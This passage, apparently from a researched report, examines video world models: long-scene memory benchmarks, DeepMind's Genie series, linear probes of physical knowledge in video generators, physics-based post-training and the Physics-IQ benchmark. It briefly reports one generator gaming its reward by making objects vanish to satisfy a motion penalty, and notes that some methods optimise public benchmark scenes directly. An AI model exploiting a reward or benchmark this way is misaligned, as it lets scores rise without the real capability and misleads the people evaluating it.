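LongWM-Bench's main score compares frames at the times when the camera is scheduled to return to its starting position, so it depends on both memory and steering. To check how much steering affected the rankings, the researchers recalculated the score using only tasks in which the camera was actually near its starting position at every scheduled return. Depending on how strictly they defined "near", this left five or six models, with an average of 27 to 54 of the 150 tasks each. The new rankings mostly matched the old ones (rank correlations from 0.77 to 1).

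That check doesn't detect a camera that never left. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 had the second-highest revisit score, 79.3, but it followed only 23.6 percent of the commands to turn, partly because the version tested had no control for looking up or down. Its videos also contained the least motion of any model's. The order of the models stayed the same under a further check, which confirmed that the camera had both left and returned, but that check covered only four models, not including Cosmos 3. Cosmos 3's high score is therefore weak evidence of good memory.

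All three benchmarks estimate the camera's position from the generated video, which is difficult if the scene changes. If a kitchen turns into a street, the software may find no usable position. LongWM-Bench dropped such cases from its stricter check, which may have removed some of the worst failures.

### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie series shows how much the best-known interactive models have improved, although the company hasn't published their sizes or training compute.

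| | Genie 2 | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | December 2024 | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Stated duration | Up to a minute | A few minutes | Around a minute of interaction; two minutes in launch reports |
| Places out of view | Could reappear accurately | Visual memory of up to a minute | Details and object permanence can drift |

In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) reported consistent worlds lasting up to a minute, but most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, the minute was a theoretical limit, and Genie 2 often started to hallucinate much earlier. In one of DeepMind's outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

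Genie 3 clearly improved on Genie 2. It doubled the vertical resolution to 720p and ran in real time, which Genie 2 could do only in a reduced version with lower quality. But its stated memory of one minute was shorter than the few minutes a session could last, so a place might change while the model was still running well. Its WorldRoamBench score fell even within the first minute, from 80.1 on tests of up to 15 seconds to 61.8 on tests of 30 to 60 seconds, though 61.8 was still the best result of the 12 models. LongWM-Bench could run Genie 3 for only 60 seconds through its public interface, so it couldn't test the model's memory over several minutes.

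Google DeepMind lists drifting object permanence among Genie 4's limitations. The drift becomes more noticeable as a simulation runs longer, after several complex changes by text prompt, or as the user moves around the scene. The company also says the model supports "around a minute of continuous interaction".

Launch reports gave a longer figure. Yang (2026), in *Google's New World Model Genie 4 Is Released*, wrote that the maximum length of a simulation had doubled from about one minute to two. The Chinese news site Ifeng, in *Google's World Model Genie 4 Seems Strong* (2026), cited The Verge in reporting that Genie 4 can keep a scene coherent for at most two minutes, twice the limit of the Genie 3 trial version. The two figures are compatible if two minutes is the maximum and one minute is what users can normally expect, but DeepMind's page gives only the lower one. Both are shorter than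 the few minutes that DeepMind stated for Genie 3, although the public version of Genie 3 stopped at one. The series has gained realism, sound and live editing since 2024, but there is little sign that the duration of its worlds has steadily increased.

Genie 4 also works with Gemini models. DeepMind says Gemini Omni grounds the simulation in how real things look and behave, and other Gemini models provide reasoning that helps keep it coherent. Ifeng reports that one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, plans events while the simulation runs. If a stove catches fire, for example, smoke should follow, then the sprinklers should start and people should react. DeepMind hasn't published a comparison with and without Gemini, so improvements in how Genie 4 simulates cause and effect aren't evidence that training on more video is enough.

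### Do the remedies depend on scale?

#### Longer context

The most direct remedy is to let the model use more of the earlier frames. The network compares each part of a new frame with all the earlier frames it has kept, so a longer history means more computation for every new frame. With standard attention, a two-minute video takes roughly four times as many comparisons as a one-minute video. The model also needs long training clips to learn to use the extra frames.

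This is the remedy closest to pure scaling, because it applies more compute to the same method. Genie 3 takes this approach, and its developers call its consistency emergent. A more efficient design can also help. SANA-WM has only 2.6 billion parameters, and part of its network uses a form of attention that needs less compute. On WorldRoamBench's longest memory tests it scored 61.0, nearly as high as Genie 3 and higher than all three models with 14 billion parameters. The result is uncertain, because SANA-WM scored only 46.5 on the medium-length tests and was poor at following commands.

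#### Retrieved memory

Another approach keeps old frames outside the context and brings back the relevant ones. A typical system works like this:

1. It saves generated frames together with the camera's position and direction.
2. Before generating the next piece, it works out what the camera is about to see.
3. It finds saved frames that show the same area.
4. The network receives those frames along with the most recent ones.

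This takes less computation than comparing every new frame with the whole history, but it makes the system more complex. Matrix-Game 3.0, which added long-term memory, has a higher memory score than Matrix-Game 2.0 in all three benchmarks (55.8 versus 45.0 in WorldRoamBench, for example). But the model also grew from 1.8 billion to 5 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The memory didn't prevent the steep decline on longer tests, and saved frames can also bring back old errors.

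#### Explicit 3D records

A system can instead store the shape of the scene. It estimates how far away each part of a frame is, places those surfaces in a shared 3D map, and projects the map into the camera's next view to get a rough picture. The network generates a finished picture from the rough one and fills in whatever the map doesn't cover. The system then adds the new surfaces to the map and repeats the process for the next view.

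Lyra 2.0, which NVIDIA designed to make explorable 3D worlds, had the highest revisit score in LongWM-Bench. Alaya-EVOKE and LingBot-World-v2 scored 69.5 and 46.4 with the same number of parameters, 14 billion, so parameter count can't explain Lyra's 33-point lead over LingBot, although the models may have had different amounts of training. Lyra was also by far the slowest, averaging 107 minutes per task compared with about 10 for LingBot, and it scored only 12.9 for processes that should keep changing.

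#### Training on the model's own output

The remaining remedy, which addresses the yellow kitchen, is to train the model to continue from its own imperfect frames. During training, the model starts from a real opening and generates the next few pieces itself. It is penalised when later frames no longer look like real video, so it learns to correct small errors before they grow.

The clearest evidence comes from the Sokoban and FlowFree puzzles in *ViDecide*, where further training on the models' own videos raised the success rate. The models stayed the same size, so the gain came from the change in training method, though it took extra compute. The puzzle videos are much simpler than a video of a walk through a house. This training also can't restore lost information. A model may learn to keep the walls white, but it still has to invent the fridge if it can no longer access any frame that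 showed it.

#### What the model sizes show

Model size may still matter, since among the ten open models in LongWM-Bench, those with more parameters tended to have higher revisit scores (rank correlation about 0.7). But the models also differ in age, design and training data, and the correlation includes Cosmos 3's doubtful score. The two LingBot models in WorldRoamBench both have 14 billion parameters, but the newer one scored 52.8 for memory and the older one 43.9, so at least some progress has come without a larger network. None of the three benchmarks compares several sizes of one design trained on the same video, so they can't measure how much longer a scene stays consistent when only the model grows.

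## Whether models hold physical knowledge that their videos do not show

A model that generates a video of a cup sinking through a table may still have information about solid objects in its activations, without that information affecting the frames. If so, tests of generated video underestimate what models have learned from scale, and a little further training might be enough to correct the videos. FlipTest gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, since the best model solved far more pairs when the prompt stated the outcome. But the prompt gave the model the answer, so researchers have to examine a model's activations to find out whether it already has that information.

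### How a linear probe works

Training and testing a linear probe takes five steps:

1. Researchers collect videos for which they know the answer, such as a ball's speed or whether the event is physically possible.
2. They run each video through the trained model, without changing its parameters, and record the activations at one layer.
3. They usually average these activations over the clip, which gives one vector h per video.
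4. Using some of the videos, they fit a weight for each number in h, so that the weighted sum predicts the answer.
5. They test the prediction on the remaining videos.

The prediction is

ŷ = w·h + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no question, the sign of ŷ gives the answer. For a quantity such as speed, the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

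A good probe score shows that the information can be decoded, but researchers need several controls before they can conclude much about the model. If they shuffle the answers among the videos and refit the probe, the score should fall to chance. They should also apply the same kind of probe to the model's input, because the information may have been just as easy to read there. Testing on new scenes shows whether the probe depends on details of the scenes used to fit it.

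Even a probe that passes all these tests doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, a model might encode a ball's speed only to draw motion blur, and the probe would detect the speed even if it had no effect on where the ball lands. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the video changes.

### Running real videos backward through a generator

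A video generator normally starts from noise, so it has no activations for a finished video. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, obtained them by running the generation process in reverse. They compressed a real or simulated video with the model's own encoder and then repeatedly stepped against the direction that the network outputs:

x(t − Δ) = x(t) − Δ·v(x(t), t)

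Here x(t) is the compressed video at time t, v is the network's output and Δ is the step size. The process starts from the clean video at t = 1 and reaches noise at t = 0 after 100 steps. When the researchers generated a video from that noise in the normal way, they got the original back with minor flaws. They recorded the activations of every layer along the way, then trained probes on 60 percent of the videos to tell possible events from impossible ones.

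Three video generators, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, were tested on IntPhys and on InfLevel, a benchmark that covers continuity, solidity and gravity. All three beat two V-JEPA 2 encoders and two sizes of VideoMAE. WAN averaged 81.27 percent, compared with 71.36 percent for the smaller V-JEPA 2 encoder. Probes on the compressed videos alone scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. The tests required judging each video on its own, which is harder than choosing the impossible video from a pair.

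The signal was weak in the first layers and strongest in layer 22 of 30 for WAN, 21 of 30 for CogVideoX and 17 of 28 for LTX. WAN's best layer reached 88.90 percent. The signal was present at nearly every noise level, but it was much weaker when the video was almost free of noise.

Esmati and colleagues added random noise to one layer at a time during generation and used their probes to measure how implausible the video became. In WAN, noise in the first nine layers reduced plausibility the most, but the probes were most accurate on other layers. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layers most affect the video. The result doesn't prove that the first nine layers handle physics, because damage to an early layer passes through every later one.

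The high scores also depended on the benchmark and the procedure. On the harder IntPhys 2, all the generators and encoders scored between about 55 and 68 percent. When the researchers ran WAN's generation process in reverse with 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82 to 57 percent, although the reconstructed video still looked good.

The network received the whole video, including the impossible event. A probe that detects a ball's disappearance afterward therefore doesn't show that the model would have predicted the ball to stay. The study tested only whether the model could recognise a violation, not whether it could generate the right continuation.

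### Was the information already in the compressed video?

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) showed that the compressed video contains the physical signal. Esmati and colleagues had concluded that the diffusion model constructs the signal, because their probes found nothing in the compressed video. The original probe used an average over all frames, which doesn't change when the frames are shuffled. Ghorbani instead divided each compressed frame of the IntPhys videos into a 4-by-4 grid and calculated how much each region changed from one frame to the next, ignoring the direction of the change. A linear probe on these numbers picked the impossible video in 77.9 percent of pairs.

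The information had to be in the transformer's input, because a network can't learn more about a video than its input contains. The transformer probably makes that information easier to use. Ghorbani's best probe classified only 62.1 percent of single videos correctly, well below WAN's average on the two benchmarks. But his result also suggests a simpler explanation for some of the high scores on IntPhys. A probe may be detecting a sudden local change, such as an object vanishing, rather than a violation of physics as such.

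Esmati and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that video diffusion models "know more than they show". At every step, a diffusion model's output implies an estimate of the finished result, so the fair test is whether the activations provide any information that this estimate doesn't. Ghorbani ran that test on models that generate human movement as animated skeletons, for which a program can calculate balance and falling exactly. He trained equally flexible probes on the activations and on the estimate, and tuned them the same way.

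Adding the activations improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01, except for predictions of how fast a jumping body would fall. In one model, they raised R² for that prediction from 0.35 to 0.43 a fifth of the way through generation, but the gain had nearly disappeared by three-fifths of the way. These models are much smaller than video generators and don't produce pictures, so the result may not apply to video generators. Still, earlier claims of hidden knowledge in video models were made without this comparison.

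### Speed, gravity and steering

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* provides better evidence that generators represent specific quantities and use at least one of them. The paper simulated rolling balls, collisions and thrown objects, added noise to the videos, and probed Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). When the answers were shuffled, the probes' average R² was −0.056, so they weren't finding patterns by chance.

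Gravity is a useful test because it can't be measured from a single frame. A linear probe recovered gravity with an R² of 0.07 to 0.12 from one compressed frame, which covers several real ones, and 0.41 to 0.81 from the model's activations for the same moment. The network therefore gathers information from across the video and stores it near the object. Ghorbani's caution applies here too, since a more flexible probe might have recovered more from the compressed video.

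After the researchers used ten videos to adjust the probes' scale and offset, the probes also worked for Wan and CogVideoX in new scenes, such as when a soda can replaced the ball or the camera moved. The median R² was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.981 and 0.977 in the original scenes. For Open-Sora, it fell from 0.842 to 0.295.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers chose starting noise that made a ball roll left, then pushed the activations toward the pattern that the probe associated with rolling right. This reversed the ball's direction more often than prompting the model to make it roll right. The prompt worked in 30 percent of Wan's videos and less than 5 percent of the other two models' videos. Pushing toward "left" never reversed the ball. So all three models use the information about direction. The researchers couldn't steer other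 quantities, including gravity, so there is no evidence that the models use them, although probes can decode them. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* notes that the probes detect physical states but don't test whether the model applies the law that connects them.

### What encoders represent

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied two encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. On IntPhys, the accuracy of probes of V-JEPA 2 was near 50 percent in the early layers, then jumped to between 85 and 95 percent about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined toward the output. This variation across layers may partly explain why V-JEPA 2 did worse than the generators in Esmati and colleagues' comparison, which averaged over all layers.

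The encoders seem to work differently from a physics engine, which would calculate an object's velocity once and use it for every task. The activation patterns that represent a ball's direction were almost unrelated to those that separate possible from impossible events, although both became readable at the same depth. Changing the represented direction required coordinated changes along dozens of dimensions. Joseph and colleagues also found attention heads in this part of the network that process small regions of space and time. Suppressing this local processing made the encoder much worse at physics tasks but barely affected its ability to classify photographs.

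Whether generators or encoders appear to contain more physics depends on the probe. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared linear probes with more flexible ones that use attention to follow events over time. They used IntPhys 2 and a benchmark of minimal video pairs, where a model has to judge both videos correctly. These are the scores for the best layer of three models:

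| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention | Minimal pairs, linear | Minimal pairs, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video, a generator | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

Random guessing would score about 17 percent on this version of IntPhys 2, which requires ranking four videos correctly, and 25 percent on the minimal pairs. The generator scored highest of the three with a linear probe and lowest with an attention probe. Esmati and colleagues used only linear probes on averaged activations, which may have favoured generators.

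These studies provide little evidence about the effect of scale. Among the three generators that Esmati and colleagues studied, those with wider networks had lower accuracy, but the models also differed in design and training. Joseph and colleagues saw a sharp jump in the largest VideoMAE-v2 encoder but not in the smaller ones, which could be due to size or training data. Punzo and colleagues found that the benchmark and the probe mattered much more than model size.

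### Can post-training improve the videos?

If a model has physical knowledge but uses it poorly, a little extra training should bring that knowledge out, including in cases the extra training didn't cover. Researchers have tried this with rewards, solved examples and an added record of the scene.

#### Rewards based on Newton's laws

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, used rewards that a program can calculate, with no human or AI judge. They first trained the generator Open-Sora 1.2 on 50,000 simulated videos of objects falling, flying through the air or sliding on ramps. In all of these, acceleration is constant. A separate network then measured φ(t), the movement of each pixel between frame t and the next, and the method, NewtonRewards, penalised the generator when

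φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1)

differed from zero. This is zero whenever velocity changes by the same amount at each step.

It is also zero if nothing moves, and the model learned to make objects vanish. The researchers therefore added a second reward that compared the objects' appearance with that in a simulated video. Without this second reward, error in the objects' acceleration fell by 24 percent, compared with 8 percent for the full method, so a worse video can get a better physics score.

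They tested the full method within the training range and on higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps:

| | Before, within range | After, within range | Before, outside range | After, outside range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity error | 0.279 | 0.263 | 0.423 | 0.382 |
| Acceleration error | 3.32 | 3.04 | 6.15 | 5.16 |

The improvement across five measures of motion and appearance averaged 9.75 percent within the range and 8.60 percent outside it. Even after the rewards, though, errors outside the range were larger than errors within it had been before them. The unfamiliar cases involved the same kinds of motion as the familiar ones, and constant acceleration was still the right rule. Le and colleagues didn't test whether the rewards helped with collisions or balance. The penalty doesn't specify the strength of gravity, since an object that floats at a steady speed would satisfy it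 perfectly.

#### A million solved examples

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) describes a much broader set of examples, with a million training videos and 150 tasks that include mazes, rotations, symmetry puzzles and some intuitive physics. Programs generate the examples and score the results from 0 to 1. The researchers trained Wan2.2 on up to 500,000 videos by adjusting a small set of added parameters, then tested it on 50 kinds of task from the training set and 50 new ones.

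| Training videos | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 100,000 | 0.701 | 0.545 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 300,000 | 0.763 | 0.601 |
| 400,000 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| People | 0.960 | 0.988 |

The improvement on new tasks was large, and the final model scored 0.685 overall, compared with 0.546 for Sora 2. But nearly all the improvement came from the first 200,000 videos. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* concludes that more data alone can't close the gap with people and suggests that current designs have fundamental limits. The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers kept the model's size and the number of added parameters fixed, and either could have caused the plateau.

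It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from physical knowledge. The original Wan2.2 often changed parts of the scene that should have stayed the same, and the researchers think the training mainly taught it to make only the requested change. That would raise scores on many new puzzles without improving its knowledge of physics. On FlipTest, the trained model did no better on average than the original.

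#### An added record of the scene

The forecast slots in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* beat ordinary fine-tuning on Physics-IQ Verified, but the test was narrow. The researchers trained on 66 events filmed from the centre and tested on the same events filmed from the left and right, so only the camera angles were new.

A broader experiment trained four generators on video from outside the benchmark. All four scored higher when generating from a starting image, by 1.5 to 6.3 points. The 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Nano rose from 37.3 to 43.6, about level with the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Super at 42.7. The slots added less than half a percent to Nano's parameters. This is good evidence that a change of design can raise scores on this benchmark as much as a fourfold increase in size.

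This result is weaker evidence that the generator already had the knowledge. The slots start with a forecast from V-JEPA, and during training the generator learns to match V-JEPA's representation of the real future. When the researchers replaced the forecast with zeros, one version of Cosmos 3 Nano fell from 36.0 to 16.8, well below its score of 30.2 without the method. Wan 2.2 fell only from 38.4 to 35.9, still above its original 32.2. Wan therefore seems to keep some of the benefit without the forecast, but V-JEPA may have supplied it during training. Empty slots that the model could use freely gave lower scores than ordinary fine-tuning.

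#### Choosing among attempts

Another approach uses the internal signal to choose a better video. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) found that linear probes could detect physical plausibility in a generator's middle layers while the video was still very noisy. It then used this signal to favour promising attempts. This made the finished videos more plausible without retraining the generator. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* read the slots partway through generation to choose among ten attempts, which raised scores by 5.6 to 15.9 percent for videos generated from a starting image.

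These methods show that the activations contain useful information about how an attempt will turn out, but they can only help if at least one of the attempts is good.

### Released knowledge or a coarse signal?

On the more optimistic reading, models learn physics from large-scale training and need only a little more training to show it in their videos. The steering experiment fits this reading well, because all three generators had already learned a representation of direction that controls the video. The gains from selecting among attempts also fit, as does Wan2.2's improvement on new tasks after training that adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The results from rewards based on Newton's laws fit less clearly, because the model had first trained on 50,000 simulated examples of the same motions and may have learned the physics from them. The Rubik's Cube model that predicted hidden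 stickers was given the correct colours during training, so its improvement doesn't show that it already had the information.

The other reading is that the signal is real but too coarse to predict outcomes. A model may represent that a ball has vanished, or roughly how fast it is moving, but not whether a box's centre of mass is just inside or just past the edge of a desk. This fits the low scores on IntPhys 2, and it fits the fact that training on half a million solved examples did not improve Wan2.2's average on FlipTest. It also fits Ghorbani's finding that a simple measure of local change can identify many impossible videos. The high scores on minimal pairs are some evidence against this reading, but those probes used complete videos, in which the outcome was already visible.

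Each reading could be right for different quantities. Direction is easy to see and affects almost every frame, while a small overhang matters only at the moment the box tips or stays put.

An experiment could test for physical knowledge before the outcome is visible. Researchers would train several sizes of one generator on the same video, then give each model still pictures of a box at various distances from its tipping point. They would train a probe to recover that distance from the model's activations early in generation. Comparing it with an equally flexible probe trained on the compressed picture would show whether the network had made the information easier to use. Researchers could then shift the activations along the direction the probe found, to see whether this changes the box's fall in the video.

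The researchers would then train all the models on the same few hundred pairs of box videos and test them on seesaws, pipes and dominoes. If scale supplies the knowledge, probes of the larger models should be accurate close to the tipping point, and those models should need fewer examples and improve on the other scenes too. If the signal is too coarse, the probes should work only when the box is far from tipping, and training on boxes should help mainly with boxes. A model might also pass the probe test but improve only on boxes. It would then have the information about the overhang, but a little training would not be enough to make it use such information in general.

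## How fast scores are rising and how much data and compute remain

The next generation of models may not share the current one's failures. A forecast depends on how quickly models have improved on the same test and how much more video and compute developers can add.

### How Physics-IQ works

Physics-IQ, which Motamed and colleagues released in early 2025, has one of the longer records of scores. They filmed 66 real experiments, including a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three fixed angles. Each video lasts eight seconds. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a text description, and generates the remaining five.

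A program marks the pixels that change between frames in the real and generated videos. It then divides the area where both show movement by the area where either does. If a ball's path covers 100 pixels in each video and the two paths share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33 percent. The program calculates three versions of this overlap: one for the whole clip, one frame by frame, and one weighted by how much movement each place has. A fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. Motamed and colleagues chose such simple measures partly because vision-language models were not sensitive enough to violations of physics.

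Even real events never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed every experiment twice and used the difference between the takes to set the scale:

score = average of (model's overlap ÷ overlap between the takes) − (model's pixel error − pixel error between the takes)

The average covers the three kinds of overlap and is multiplied by 100. Two real takes overlapped by only 67.8 percent for the whole clip, so the ball in the example would get 33/67.8, or 49 percent, on that measure. A score of 100 means a generated video matches the real one about as well as a second take does.

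In the first results, Google's VideoPoet scored highest, with 29.5, when it was given the three-second opening. The best score from a single image was 22.8, for Runway Gen 3, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, with 10.0. VideoPoet could show paint smearing on glass. In a scene where a burning match is lowered into water, Runway's model added a candle, which the match then lit.

Sora's videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly picked the generated video from a pair only 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, close to guessing, compared with 86.9 percent for one version of Google's Lumiere. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, and their results show that a model can look convincing and still score badly. However, with only eight models, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, and Sora lost some points for cutting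 to new camera shots.

### Scores since 2025

These scores under the original rules come from Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* leaderboard and from tests in *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026).

| Date of score | Model | From one image | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | – |
| February 2025 | VideoPoet | 20.3 | 29.5 |
| April 2025 | MAGI-1 | 30.2 | 56.0 |
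| October 2025 | Sora 2 | 42.8 | – |
| April 2026 | Sora 2 | 12.7 | – |
| 2026 | Grok Imagine | 32.9 | – |
| 2026 | Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | – |

The best single-image score nearly doubled in eight months, but none of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested in 2026 matched Sora 2's score from October 2025. Sora 2, one of the six, had fallen to 13.5 by December and scored 12.7 with the same prompts in 2026. The researchers don't explain the drop, but clearer prompts that asked for a fixed camera reduced unwanted camera movement and raised the score to 25.3. A company can change a closed model without changing its name, so a score may soon be out of date.

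Models score higher when given the opening of a video because it shows how fast things are moving. MAGI-1 scored 56.0 with a video opening and 30.2 without one, so a chart that mixed the two kinds of input would exaggerate the progress.

Generating several videos and choosing the best also raises scores. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, made 16 continuations of each scene with the 24-billion-parameter MAGI-1, then used a program to choose the one whose frames changed most smoothly. The score rose from 50.0 to 64.5 without retraining. Choosing with knowledge of the right answer would have given 72.9. As *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) points out, the benchmark gives higher scores for overlap with a recorded motion, so several attempts give a model more chances to match it.

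The test itself also had flaws. Rädsch and colleagues found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. Their corrected version, Physics-IQ Verified, removes that movement and gives every video and every measure equal weight. It moved Wan 2.2 from first to third among the six models. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Get the Next Moment Right*, published scores on this version in November:

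| Model | From one image | From three seconds of video |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 36.4 | 42.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 31.2 | – |
| CogVideoX-5B | 29.3 | – |
| MAGI-1, 4.5 billion parameters | 27.6 | 37.6 |
| LTX-Video 0.9.8 | 27.0 | 39.9 |
| LTX-2.5 | 25.4 | 44.7 |
| Wan2.2-VACE | 23.8 | 35.7 |

When generating from a single image, MiniMax H3 scored only 7 points higher than the much older CogVideoX-5B. LTX-2.5 scored higher than its predecessor when given an opening video clip, but slightly lower without one.

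Under the corrected scoring, the single Sora 2 run from October 2025 gets 40.6. The highest 2026 single-image score for an unmodified model in these studies is 42.7, which *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports for Cosmos 3 Super. That would be a gain of about two points, but the uncertainty between studies is much larger. The smaller Cosmos 3 Nano, for example, scored 37.3 in that paper but 29.1 when Rädsch and colleagues tested it. Single-image scores therefore show no clear rise since late 2025, though neither Rädsch and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested Google's latest generators, which may score higher.

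Some recent gains also come from changes in method. Liu and colleagues examined 100 videos from each of two models and found that in most failures, the expected event never happened or a different one replaced it. For example, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel went back onto the table. Their system uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to plan the next event, generates a short clip, and tries again if the event doesn't happen. This raised MiniMax H3's score to 38.4 when it was given an image and 47.4 when it was given video. *Phantom* (2026), which models physical dynamics alongside the picture, raised the single-image score of a Wan 2.2 model by 33.9 percent on the original test.

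### Relations between moving objects

Physics-IQ compares each video with one recorded outcome. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, instead test whether two objects in the same video move consistently with each other. In one test, blocks of different mass slide down two slopes that are equally steep and rough. Gravity pulls a block down the slope with a force of m·g·sin θ, and friction resists with μ·m·g·cos θ, where m is the mass, g the strength of gravity, θ the angle and μ the roughness. Dividing the difference by the mass gives the acceleration:

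a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

The mass cancels out, so both blocks should reach the bottom together. A video of one sliding block could look right at many speeds, but a video of two is visibly wrong if they arrive at different times.

For most of the eight kinds of motion, the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

where F₁ and F₂ are quantities that should be equal, such as the two arrival times. The scale is lenient, since blocks that arrive after 1.0 and 1.5 seconds still score 0.8.

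| Model | Sliding blocks | Falling balls | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 14 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 14 billion | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos-2.5, 2 billion | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger model scored higher overall in both the Cosmos and Wan families, although the paper concludes that increasing a network's size does not improve its physical consistency. The larger Cosmos model did worse than the smaller one on bouncing balls, and both larger models did worse on collisions. The Wan models also differ in more than size.

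Misunderstood physical laws are probably not the only cause of the low scores. For timing errors alone to produce a score of 0.08, one block would have to take about 24 times as long as the other. For collisions and thrown balls, the score is the share of scenes in which the correct object goes farther. Guessing should therefore give about 0.5, but no model scored above 0.25 on either. Many videos probably didn't show a usable event, although the benchmark is meant to filter out videos without basic plausible motion. The results are good evidence that these models can't simulate the scenes reliably, but weaker evidence about which laws they have learned.

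### Why a high score might not carry over

A future model could score close to 100 on Physics-IQ and still get basic physics wrong, for example by making the heavier block arrive first. The benchmark has only 66 experiments, and the films are public. Developers competed on them in a 2025 challenge, and Rädsch and colleagues note that some methods directly optimise the score. A team could keep changes that improve results on the experiment with the duck and the dominoes without learning whether they help with a different obstacle.

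A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with physics. Keeping the camera fixed can raise it, as it did for Sora 2. In Internò and colleagues' experiment, the selection methods that scored higher on Physics-IQ also tended to choose videos with less movement. That is an improvement if the movement was spurious, but a method that selects for smooth motion might reject a correct video of a cup shattering.

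The opposite error is also possible, because a model would lose points if its generated domino fell in a physically valid way that differed from both takes. Testing the same laws with new objects and arrangements would help with both problems, particularly if developers couldn't see the scenes beforehand. Thozhiyoor and colleagues are withholding their full real videos for this reason, but are releasing the opening frames.

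### How much useful video is left

Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, finds it hard to imagine running out of video. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) gives an idea of how much of it is usable. The company collected 3 billion source videos and, after cutting and filtering them, kept 347.7 million clips for the main training run. Even if every clip came from a different source, about 88 percent of the videos contributed nothing to that run.

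Those clips would total about 1 million hours if they averaged 10 seconds each, and about 2.9 million if they averaged 30. For comparison, V-JEPA 2 trained on about 1.7 million hours. The figure for an early version of Cosmos was 20 million hours, but that may be the amount of footage before filtering.

A large company can collect at least 3 billion videos, but that total is a poor measure of how many different events the videos show. To remove duplicates, NVIDIA turned each clip into a vector, sorted the vectors into 20,000 groups and deleted near-copies within each group. It also rejected static, rotated and split-screen videos. Higher resolution increases the amount of data without adding events. In Cosmos 3, a 720p frame produces 15 times as many tokens as the same frame at the lowest resolution.

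NVIDIA found that even this collection contained comparatively little footage of robots, warehouses and unusual driving, and that its model often performed poorly on physical interactions in those settings. NVIDIA therefore trained the model further on 74.7 million selected clips, about 10 percent of which it had collected for difficult cases such as fast, complex motion.

#### Video with recorded actions

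Video that records what someone did, as well as what happened next, is much scarcer. NVIDIA assembled 61,300 hours of it:

| Source | Hours |
|---|---|
| Cameras on people's heads, with hand positions | 41,300 |
| Driving | 10,000 |
| Robots | 5,400 |
| Camera movements estimated from ordinary video | 4,600 |

More than 80 percent of the robot hours come from one type of robot, AgiBot. The supply could grow quickly, since a thousand robots working eight hours a day would record 8,000 hours daily. Most of that would be repetition unless the robots were given varied tasks. Failed attempts are also useful, and NVIDIA kept them so that the model could learn what happens when an action goes wrong.

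Software can also estimate actions from ordinary video, as NVIDIA did for camera movements. This could add a lot of labelled data, but the force of a grip is harder to estimate than a camera's path.

Ownership limits the supply further. Two-thirds of the total is proprietary footage from head-mounted cameras, and the driving data comes from NVIDIA's own vehicle recordings. Other developers would have to license such footage or film their own. Copyright and privacy can also keep developers from using videos that anyone can watch online.

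#### Simulated video

Simulation can supply rare events on demand, with exact labels and fewer rights problems. NVIDIA made and released five sets of simulated scenes, covering physical interactions, robots, driving, people and warehouses. The warehouse scenes include people near forklifts, which would be dangerous to film.

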